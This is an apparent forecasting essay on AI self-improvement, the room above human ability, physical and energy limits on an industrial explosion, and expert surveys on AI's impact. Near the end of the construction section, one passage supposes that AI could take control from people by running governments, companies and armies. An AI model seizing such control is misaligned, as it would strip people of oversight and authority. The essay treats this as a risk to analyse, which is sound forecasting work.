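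| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

This partly answers the objection that the last research tasks will be hard to automate. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though AI never takes over every task, if the human share shrinks quickly enough. But METR's tests are mostly well-defined software problems. Choosing which research direction is worth a year's work differs from these problems in more than length, so the estimated return on capability may be too high.

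Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain. Estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from 9% to more than threefold, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes an explosion look too likely. But it includes little benefit from AI with better research judgment than any person, so it may understate the chance of an explosion.

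None of these models shows AI going far beyond people. Tadepalli's measure of capability covers only tasks that people can do, and it counts greater skill at them as efficiency. Ord says that models like the one by Davidson and colleagues describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers soars but they don't necessarily get smarter. He considers this a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI smarter. That is reasonable, but no one has modelled how quickly they would succeed.

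Cunningham and colleagues describe how the loop could speed up without producing a superintelligence. AI needs only a narrow set of skills to improve its own algorithms, and computers can check much of that work. AI could get much better at those skills, and at mathematics and programming, while remaining mediocre at work that nobody can check quickly. Some gains would also run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, AI can at most double its speed. This could keep AI at level 9 for a long time, which Mowshowitz finds hard to imagine. It might not last, because an AI that excelled at improving algorithms might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in every other field.

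### What the laboratories report about their own research

Only AI companies can see directly whether the loop is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues report that, with only high-level human supervision, Claude completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check them.

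The automated share of the work rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which is very fast, but this share doesn't measure how fast research advances. If the automated 26% took no time and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only about 35% faster. Help with the other 74% could increase that speedup, while time spent checking Claude's work would reduce it.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. In a survey described in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point over the 16-point rise in Claude's score since early 2025. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.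 Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is probably an overestimate, but that the gain from each point is growing. Chan and colleagues conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Google DeepMind was more cautious in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster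 Gemini releases* (2026).

The two companies' figures are compatible. AI can do a quarter of the work without noticeably changing the pace of progress, especially if experiments or human decisions set that pace. Google DeepMind's October finding is more direct evidence about an explosion because it concerns the speed of progress. Kavukcuoglu's later remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, though it could reflect a real change since the period the report covered. If AI were already driving a self-sustaining acceleration, scores should keep rising above their old trend even when chips and staff grow no faster than before. A single score above the trend, like Claude Fable 5.2's, isn't enough to establish a sustained rise.

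## How much room there is above human ability

If the best human experts are already close to the limit of what any mind can do, AI that improves AI should catch up with them and then slow down, however many AI researchers are at work. The arguments for such a limit need answering, because everything Mowshowitz says about superintelligence depends on their being wrong.

### Whether learning from people limits AI to their level

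Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote. A model that did this perfectly would write as people do, mistakes included, so it might seem unable to surpass human ability.

A language model learns from the writing of specialists in many fields, so one that only matched each specialist in their own field would already know far more than anyone alive. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A chemist who reports a measurement reads the number off an instrument, while a model that predicts the number has to work it out.

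Developers also no longer rely on imitation alone. After the prediction stage, called pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, whatever method it uses. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

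The clearest example is the board game Go. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave its program AlphaGo Zero only the rules and let it play against itself. After three days it won all 100 games against an earlier version, which had started by studying human games and had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

If models had little left to learn from human writing, pretraining should also be levelling off. OpenAI recently published how well 13 of its models predict text they have not seen, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the standard measure of error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, so the result is better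 evidence about programming than about medicine or law.

The argument from human data is strongest where nobody can check the answer. An AI that learns business strategy from people's ratings learns what the raters approve of, and they may not recognise a plan that is better than any they could devise. In such fields, AI could stay near the human level for a long time, until it can learn from the results of its plans.

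### Problems that stay hard for any mind

Some problems stay hard however intelligent the solver is. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately extends a useful forecast by less than a week. Other problems are intractable because the work grows exponentially with their size. If each extra delivery on a route doubles the number of possibilities to search, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more deliveries. A superintelligence would face the same limits, so there is good reason to doubt that it could predict elections or share prices decades ahead.

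These limits need not fall at the human level, though. No computer can search every possible game of chess, yet chess programs beat every human player, because a good approximation is enough to win. For many other intractable problems too, an exact solution may be out of reach while much better approximate ones remain to be found.

Chaos also limits prediction more than it limits control. A pilot can't predict each gust of wind but keeps the aircraft level by constantly making corrections. An AI that noticed changes sooner and reacted faster would have less need to predict them.

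### Whether extra intelligence stops paying

AI might also become much more intelligent but gain little from it. The cleverest people rarely run governments or large companies, where patience, allies, money and luck often matter more than intelligence. Chess gives this argument some support, because beyond a certain level extra skill no longer changes the result of an ordinary game. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that the best chess programs would draw with each other endlessly from the normal starting position. Tournament organisers therefore start them from lopsided positions to find out which is better.

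However, that level is far above the best people, since the top programs never lose to a human. Chess also has fixed rules and a best possible result. Nobody knows of a comparable limit in medicine or engineering, where one better design can lead to others.

Small advantages can also bring large rewards when people compete. Lewis points out that the footballer Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times faster or kick the ball ten times harder than a typical professional, yet the greatest players can win many times more money and championships. An AI that was slightly better than its rivals at trading or hacking could likewise take most of the winnings.

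In science, the returns to thinking often diminish because researchers have to wait for experiments. That limits how quickly ability changes the world, but it doesn't prevent ability from rising.

Returns can also diminish without reaching a ceiling. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power brought one equal step in ability. Returns would fall steeply, because each step would need ten times as much computing power as the one before, but twenty more steps could still take AI very far. The number of tenfold increases that are physically possible therefore matters.

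### How far away the physical limits are

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much room AI has left to improve in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). The paper measures this room in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises tenfold. The estimate is in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and leaves out laws, costs and other human constraints.

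**Software.** Forethought compares AI training with human learning, which it estimates takes 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would do that many in about thirty years. Forethought assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6, then a future model, with 10²⁹ operations. If each operation in the model were as useful as one in the brain, the model would need 100,000 times as many as a person to learn about as much. Matching the brain would therefore improve training efficiency by 5 orders of magnitude.

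The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to fit the brain into a body and could improve it only by blind trial and error. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that better data and better algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

**Chip technology.** In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

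minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree) and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At room temperature, T is about 300 and the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

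3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule

Today's chips reach about 10¹³, which leaves room to improve by a factor of 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The present kind of chip can provide only about 2 of those orders, and the rest would require technology that nobody has built. But "reversible" computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

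**Chip production.** Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise about a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would be a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply the energy by another billion (9 orders of magnitude).

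| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's output | 9 | 32 |

Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. Some of the figures are also more certain than others. Physicists know how much energy the Sun gives off, but nobody knows how much better a learning system could be than a brain. The estimate for that step alone ranges from 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, so the high end is a million times the low end.

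A physical limit also isn't a forecast of how far AI will get. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes an earlier guess by Tom Davidson that if improvements in AI software started accelerating, the acceleration would last only 2 or 3 orders of magnitude.

### What cheaper training does to the estimate

An estimate of 10²⁹ operations now looks much too high for a model near the human level. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models set new records for capability. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

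With 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁹, the gap to a human lifetime shrinks from 5 orders of magnitude to 2. Adding the same 4 to 10 orders for improvements beyond the brain gives 6 to 12 orders for software, with a midpoint of 9. The totals fall from 23 orders to 20 with energy from Earth, and from 32 to 29 with all the Sun's output.

The lower totals are also more consistent. Forethought measured the room for better and more numerous chips starting from 2025 chips, but it measured the room for better software starting from a future model whose training would have needed far more computing power than anyone had used by 2025. It therefore counted part of the hardware growth twice. Measuring both from today's models removes most of this double counting.

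Losing 3 orders of magnitude hardly changes the case against a ceiling. Without new kinds of chips or a larger energy supply, 9 orders of magnitude from software and 2 from present chip technology would still leave a factor of 100 billion. If the software gain is at the bottom of its range, the factor is 100 million.

The comparison with a human lifetime is only approximate, for several reasons:

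- **Kaplan's figure covers most models, not all.** backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that it includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations. But in a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the most powerful ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If they used ten times as much, the gap is 3 orders.
- **Nobody knows how much computing a brain does.** The figure for a human lifetime could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.
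- **Claude and a person don't learn the same things.** Claude knows far more facts and languages than anyone does, which makes its training look more efficient than the comparison implies. It also needs far more examples to learn a new skill, which makes its training look less efficient.
- **A newborn doesn't start from nothing.** Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the estimate leaves out the work of finding an equally good starting point for AI.

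The gap could therefore be 1 or 4 orders of magnitude. It is unlikely to be as large as the original 5, but how far software could surpass the brain is even more uncertain.

### Why effective compute is not ability

Nobody knows how much ability each further tenfold increase in effective compute would add, so an increase of twenty orders of magnitude doesn't imply AI that is 10²⁰ times smarter.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* equates thirty years of progress at the recent pace with about 30 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or one a year, unless a new approach to AI needs less. At that rate, the 9 orders of magnitude still available from software would bring about nine years of progress, more than the nearly eight years between GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and today's models. This rough rate is a useful guide for the next few orders of magnitude, but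 nobody has data on the tenth or the twentieth.

Even in the past, pretraining loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only loosely linked to capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan explains that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. When the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall several times faster in 2026, the improvement in their measured capability did not speed up to match.

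Gundlach and colleagues found that many software improvements help more in larger training runs, so a gain in effective compute depends on the size of the run used to measure it. This makes a total of 20 orders of magnitude less exact than it looks, though Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the dependence on scale makes little difference to whether AI research could accelerate.

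Lewis argues that no existing measure of capability can fill the gap, because tests can usually show that one model is better than another but not how much better. METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, for example, rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability grew in proportion to the time horizon, that update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, has risen along a fairly straight line. Lewis shows that the two trends are closely related, because each extra 6% of METR's tasks that a model completes roughly doubles its time horizon.

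This also makes claims of acceleration hard to judge. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Lewis suspects that new tests produced some of the effect. Tests published since the start of 2024 separate stronger from weaker models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests, so the same real improvement would look larger on them. Lewis doesn't consider this explanation proven, and even if it is correct, there is still evidence that models keep getting better.

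A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that AI has room for many more improvements, but should distrust any claim that a certain amount of computing power will make it ten or a thousand times as capable as a person.

### Where AI has passed the best people

No scale reliably measures ability above the human level, so the best evidence comes from particular tasks. Chess and Go programs have beaten the best players for years, but games are narrow and could be a special case. The recent results in mathematics and cryptography are more informative because they come from general-purpose models working on problems that experts had tried hard to solve.

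Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to do since 1859. The proof shows that more was possible than mathematicians could achieve by themselves. Because Alpöge guided Claude's approach, it doesn't show that an AI working alone surpasses every mathematician.

Computer security provides a similar case. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new attack, found by one of its internal models, on some of the lattice problems that cryptographers use to protect data against quantum computers. Specialists had studied such problems for years without finding it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the current American standards, so it is a research discovery and not a practical break-in.

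These examples show that human ability is not a general limit on AI. They don't show that AI will surpass people at everything, because games, proofs and many attacks on encryption have results that a computer can check. AI still does worse than people at much office work, as Epoch AI's trial showed, at physical work, and at learning a new job from a few examples.

Lewis compares these differences to a bat scientist's verdict on humans, "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar". An AI can be far better than people in one respect and far worse in another, so there may never be a single moment when it passes the human level.

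Some achievements may also require abilities that ordinary tests don't measure. Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. That physicist might never have discovered it, despite being able to do most of Einstein's routine calculations. An AI could therefore be a hundred times faster than an average expert and still be unable to do what the best expert did. Einstein also had to work out what the new theory should explain, whereas people had already posed the problems solved in the mathematical and cryptographic results above.

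## How fast very capable AI could change the physical world

An AI far more capable than people might still have to wait for power stations, medical trials and building permits. In July 2026 Epoch AI complained that researchers have thought carefully about how capable AI may become but rarely about how hard particular technologies are to build. People who expect molecular machines or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of automated research are assuming that the main obstacle is a shortage of brilliant workers, which may be true of only some technologies.

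### Working out what a technology requires

Epoch AI proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. State some assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long those workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

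Engineers have sometimes done the last step well without AI. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of a rocket and calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen would produce exhaust fast enough for a rocket to escape the Earth's gravity, but that gunpowder would not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke worked out that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals almost everywhere, about 19 years before anyone did it. Epoch AI picked these cases to illustrate its point, and warns that the record might look much worse if the failed attempts were visible too.

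Both men showed that something was possible, which is easier than predicting when it will exist. The decades that followed were spent on engineering, testing and raising money. AI could greatly shorten the engineering, but it is less clear how much it could shorten the testing and fundraising.

Epoch AI argues that we can predict some of what a superintelligence could build even if, as some people object, nobody can model one. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Smarter AIs might also build technologies that the expert-level ones couldn't, by finding a route that the experts had missed.

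### How much intelligence adds to research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models how much AI could speed up research. He borrows the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to describe the extra progress that comes from extra intelligence. In the model, these returns depend on the share of research tasks that AI does, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks.

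A number called θ measures the bottlenecks. If θ is 1, a gain on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. If θ is negative, the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Suppose that AI does some tasks infinitely well, and let u be the share of today's research budget that pays for all the other tasks. The model then gives an upper limit:

greatest possible speed-up = (1/u)^(1 − 1/θ)

When θ is −1, the limit is 1/u². The table uses this value of θ and assumes that researchers' pay makes up two thirds of research spending, with machines, buildings and materials making up the rest.

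| What AI does infinitely well | Budget share left over (u) | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.4 times |
| All of the non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| Those and a quarter of researchers' tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Those and half of researchers' tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
| Those and 90% of researchers' tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The range of research tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does a few of them. Benjamin Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times faster. With these numbers, AI can't achieve that at any level of intelligence until it takes over about half of what researchers do. Once it has taken over 80%, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach that threshold.

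The case for setting θ at −1 comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of roughly −1. But they compared the people in research teams, not machines. Benjamin Jones also points out that economics has progressed slowly despite vastly faster computers. This evidence has the same weakness as Charles Jones's evidence about cheap computing, because people still had to choose the questions.

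### A field that thinks and a field that waits

Almost all the work in pure mathematics is thinking. If only 5% of the budget went to tasks that AI couldn't improve, AI could speed up the work at most 400-fold. Checking proofs needn't slow the work either, because a computer can do it.

Drug development is different because much of the money goes on laboratory experiments and trials in patients. If those make up 60% of the budget and AI doesn't improve them, the limit is about 2.8. The formula assumes that laboratories move the money they save to the remaining tasks, which is why it gives larger gains than the weak-links formula for the same bottlenecks. Even 2.8 may be too high, because the extra money can pay for more trials but can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

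If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are spent in trials, instant thinking would still leave the six years of trials. But AI could also choose better drugs to test. If half of the drugs that entered trials succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines. Waiting therefore delays the first results more than it limits how many eventually arrive. Some trials might also become shorter if researchers found an early chemical sign that reliably predicted whether patients would live longer, but proving that the sign was reliable would itself take long trials.

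Slow tasks limit progress in each field, and slow fields in turn limit the economy. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". For example, a cure for heart disease adds less to life expectancy if cancer and dementia remain uncured.

His model takes the research budget as given. An economy that could rapidly build more laboratories, instruments and factories would have a much larger research budget, so the speed of physical production affects research too.

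### How fast factories could copy themselves

Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes three stages in which AI could speed up physical production. In the first, AI directs human workers, and output rises tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace those workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling about once a year with today's physical technology. In the third, very small machines build things even faster, because small objects take less time to make.

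The tenfold figure for the first stage is the least convincing. Forethought reaches it by multiplying three rough gains: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. But the best firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, and many people would resent an AI that directed their every movement. A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion* argues instead that the estimate is too low, because the best workers may be so far above the average.

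There is better evidence for the second stage. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and owners reinvested everything it produced. He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that aluminium smelters need. He estimates that physical output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if owners reinvested half.

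Binder's estimate is cautious in that it assumes no new technology beyond the AI and the robots, and uses production methods from 2017. His assumption that AGI quickly leads to capable robots is more optimistic. To support it, he points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work when something intelligent controls them. But he concedes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, which suggests that those machines were worse or more expensive than human hands.

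Forethought and Binder both estimate a doubling time of about a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Both rely on American industrial statistics, and Binder helped to suggest Forethought's approach.

Yearly doubling also wouldn't start immediately, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the next two. During that period, the prices of physical goods would rise as investors competed for machinery and construction workers.

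### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Energy is the tightest constraint in Binder's tables, so in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* he designs a power system for the fastest possible growth. Epoch AI knows of no other public work that uses this method. The central quantity is the energy payback time, the time a system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. This limits how fast any economy that runs on the system can grow.

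Ordinary solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because they contain enough material to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder's panels, which last one year, are plastic films weighing about 100 grams per square metre. Robots unroll them on the ground and fasten them with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light very well, generate the electricity. Batteries made from iron ore store some of it for the night, and aluminium lines carry it up to 1,000 kilometres.

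Building this system takes about 0.9 million joules for each watt of average power it produces. One watt is one joule a second, so the system produces that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or a little over ten days. Including the energy and time needed to build the factories gives a doubling time of 16 days. Other versions of the design double in ten days to a month, even with twelve days of delay at every link in the supply chain.

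The design needs abundant robot labour and several technologies that nobody has used on a large scale. A catalyst in the batteries, for example, has to work for a year, but laboratories have run it for only hundreds of hours. Binder allows for decades of engineering advances, which AI would have to make first. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's current power use. Seawater could supply more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium.

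The economy also wouldn't necessarily double in weeks just because the power supply did. Binder calculates that with today's production methods, and factories running at emergency rates, the economy could double in about seven months. Making all energy free would shorten that only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks mining and smelting could speed up enough, but production of robots, vehicles and computer chips might not, since they have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

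Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. The comment is fair, because the solar design shows that energy need not prevent very fast growth but gives no reason to expect that people would build it or that everything else would keep up.

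### Why fast-breeding organisms are a poor guide

Forethought's estimate for the third stage relies partly on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that machines that copy themselves could double in days or weeks at the fastest. Epoch AI accepts that the flies show that physical things can double very fast, but considers them weak evidence about AI, because a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing among bacteria, flies, rats and elephants.

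Organisms also differ from robot factories in what they do and what they start with. Some algae double every few hours, but Binder notes that they can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send energy over long distances. A fly finds its materials ready-made in rotting fruit, while a robot factory has to start from ore. But biology doesn't set a maximum speed. Another comment under the Forethought note points out that there was no evolutionary pressure toward the fastest possible design.

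Binder's method gives firmer limits because it starts from the energy that materials require. Very small machines would still have to store power overnight and move it around, so their doubling time would still be on the scale of weeks. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out doubling in several days.

### What slows construction today

World electricity use is growing far more slowly than in any of these scenarios. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. At 3.8% a year, demand doubles in about 19 years, more than 400 times Binder's 16 days.

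AI's own share is growing faster. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is roughly twice the 485 used in 2025. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites alone would have a capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and describes power grids as a tighter bottleneck than chips.

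Higher spending hasn't removed these constraints so far. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows spending by the largest technology companies rising steeply, while the agency's central forecast for 2030 stays close to the one from 2025. The slides list the bottlenecks on a timeline of two to six years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip). IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts that the memory shortage will last at least until the end of 2027. Memory and packaging belong to the kind of long supply chain that Binder's solar calculation leaves out.

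All of these are delays, however. The IEA thinks investment in new capacity could push demand above its forecast after 2030. Rules also cause some of the waiting. According to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in 'new era' for energy, says IEA*, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in queues for grid connections, and better grid technology and regulatory reform could free enough capacity for 1,200 to 1,600 gigawatts of them. The IEA also estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, though people keep finding new uses that need far more energy.

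### Law and public consent

Local opposition to data centres is already growing, and Binder's solar power would require the public to accept much more. Panels producing about 40 watts per square metre would need an area about the size of Sweden to replace the world's present energy supply. At 1,000 terawatts, they would cover about a sixth of the world's land, and robots would have to replace all of them every year. Deserts could hold the panels in the early stages, but the later stages would require people to give up land that they live on, farm or want to leave wild.

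Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not to stop it, because rival countries wouldn't all hold back for long. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage, and whether such a government could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. Rivalry does less to reduce ordinary caution, since a country can compete hard in weapons and steel while insisting on full trials for new medicines.

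### Delays and permanent limits

| Constraint | Kind of limit | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grids, turbines, memory and chip packaging | Delay | Two to six years for each round of expansion |
| Too few robots and machine tools | Delay | Several years before output first doubles |
| Trials and other slow experiments | Delay, and partly a lasting limit on speed | Years for each new product, though many can run at once |
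| Scarce minerals | Mostly delay | Higher costs and a search for substitutes |
| Law and public consent | Delay, or a ceiling if nearly every large country agrees | Anywhere from a few years to permanent |
| Minimum energy needed to make materials | Permanent limit on speed | Payback at best about three times faster than in Binder's design |
| Land and sunlight | Permanent limit on size | About 300 times today's energy use, even with panels on all land |

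The permanent physical limits are too distant to keep AI below level 10. An economy that used 300 times as much energy as today's would be unrecognisable, and energy use would grow that much in just over eight years if it doubled every year. Only a lasting political choice, or essential work that machines never learn to do, could keep the physical economy near its present size.

Delays can greatly change a forecast for a specific year. Suppose that once AI and robots can do all human work, output takes five years to double and then doubles every year. If they reach that point in 2032, output in 2040 will be sixteen times its 2032 level. If they reach it in 2036, output will not yet have doubled by 2040.

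Level 9 depends less on construction. The printing press changed the course of history without multiplying the world's factories, and AI could do the same by changing science, education and government while the physical economy grew at an ordinary pace. Slow acceleration would also be enough to reach Level 9, given time. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised yearly productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards would be about 50 times higher after 150 years.

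How much these delays matter for level 10 depends on which version a forecaster has in mind. An enormous robot economy would face every delay in the table. AI taking control from people might not, because AI could run governments, companies and armies with existing power stations and factories. Slow construction is therefore a strong reason to doubt that the robot economy will arrive soon, but only a weak reason to doubt that people could lose control.

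## What experts and forecasters expect

The arguments about growth, self-improving AI and slow construction allow very different forecasts, so it helps to know how informed people weigh them. Specialists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) give probabilities on Silver's scale. In a separate survey, economists and AI specialists estimate how fast the economy would grow if AI reached certain abilities. Bond prices may also show what investors expect.

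### The panel and its question

The Forecasting Research Institute chose LEAP's experts from the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Murphy and colleagues report that 40% of the experts come from computer science, 35% from policy, 15% from industry and 10% from economics. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

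The question about Silver's scale concerns the end of 2040, and the scale's examples for level 9 include the Industrial Revolution, agriculture and the wheel. Anyone who expects AI to match the Industrial Revolution by then would therefore answer level 9. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, which on a literal reading of the scale means level 10.

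The table shows the average probabilities from the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026.

| | Experts, 2025 | Public, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below | 37% | 57% | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8 | 31% | 21% | 35% | 34% |
| Levels 9 and 10 | 32% | 22% | 35% | 31.5% |

In 2026 the experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, for a total of 35% for the top two levels. Superforecasters gave them 23% and 8.5%.

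### How the answers changed

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves. The experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Opinions changed more about which level is most likely. Among the experts who answered twice, the share who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 (38%) and level 8 in 2026 (43%).

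Most of the movement was therefore towards level 8, from people who had expected less. The experts' probability for levels 9 and 10 rose by only three points. Individual answers were also unstable. In nine months, 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one and 11% lowered it by more than one. AI improved quickly during that time, so the large reductions are hard to explain by news. Some of those changes probably happened because people read the scale differently on different days.

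The written explanations from the first wave support this. Panelists disagreed about where AI already stood. Some placed it at level 5 or 6 and saw it as an extension of the internet, while others thought it had reached level 7 or even level 8. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give different answers.

The panelists mostly made the same arguments about the future as economists and AI researchers. Those who expected a high level of impact wrote that AI would eventually surpass human intelligence and improve itself. Those who expected a low level pointed to shortages of energy and chips, and to bottlenecks that will become noticeable only when everything around them speeds up.

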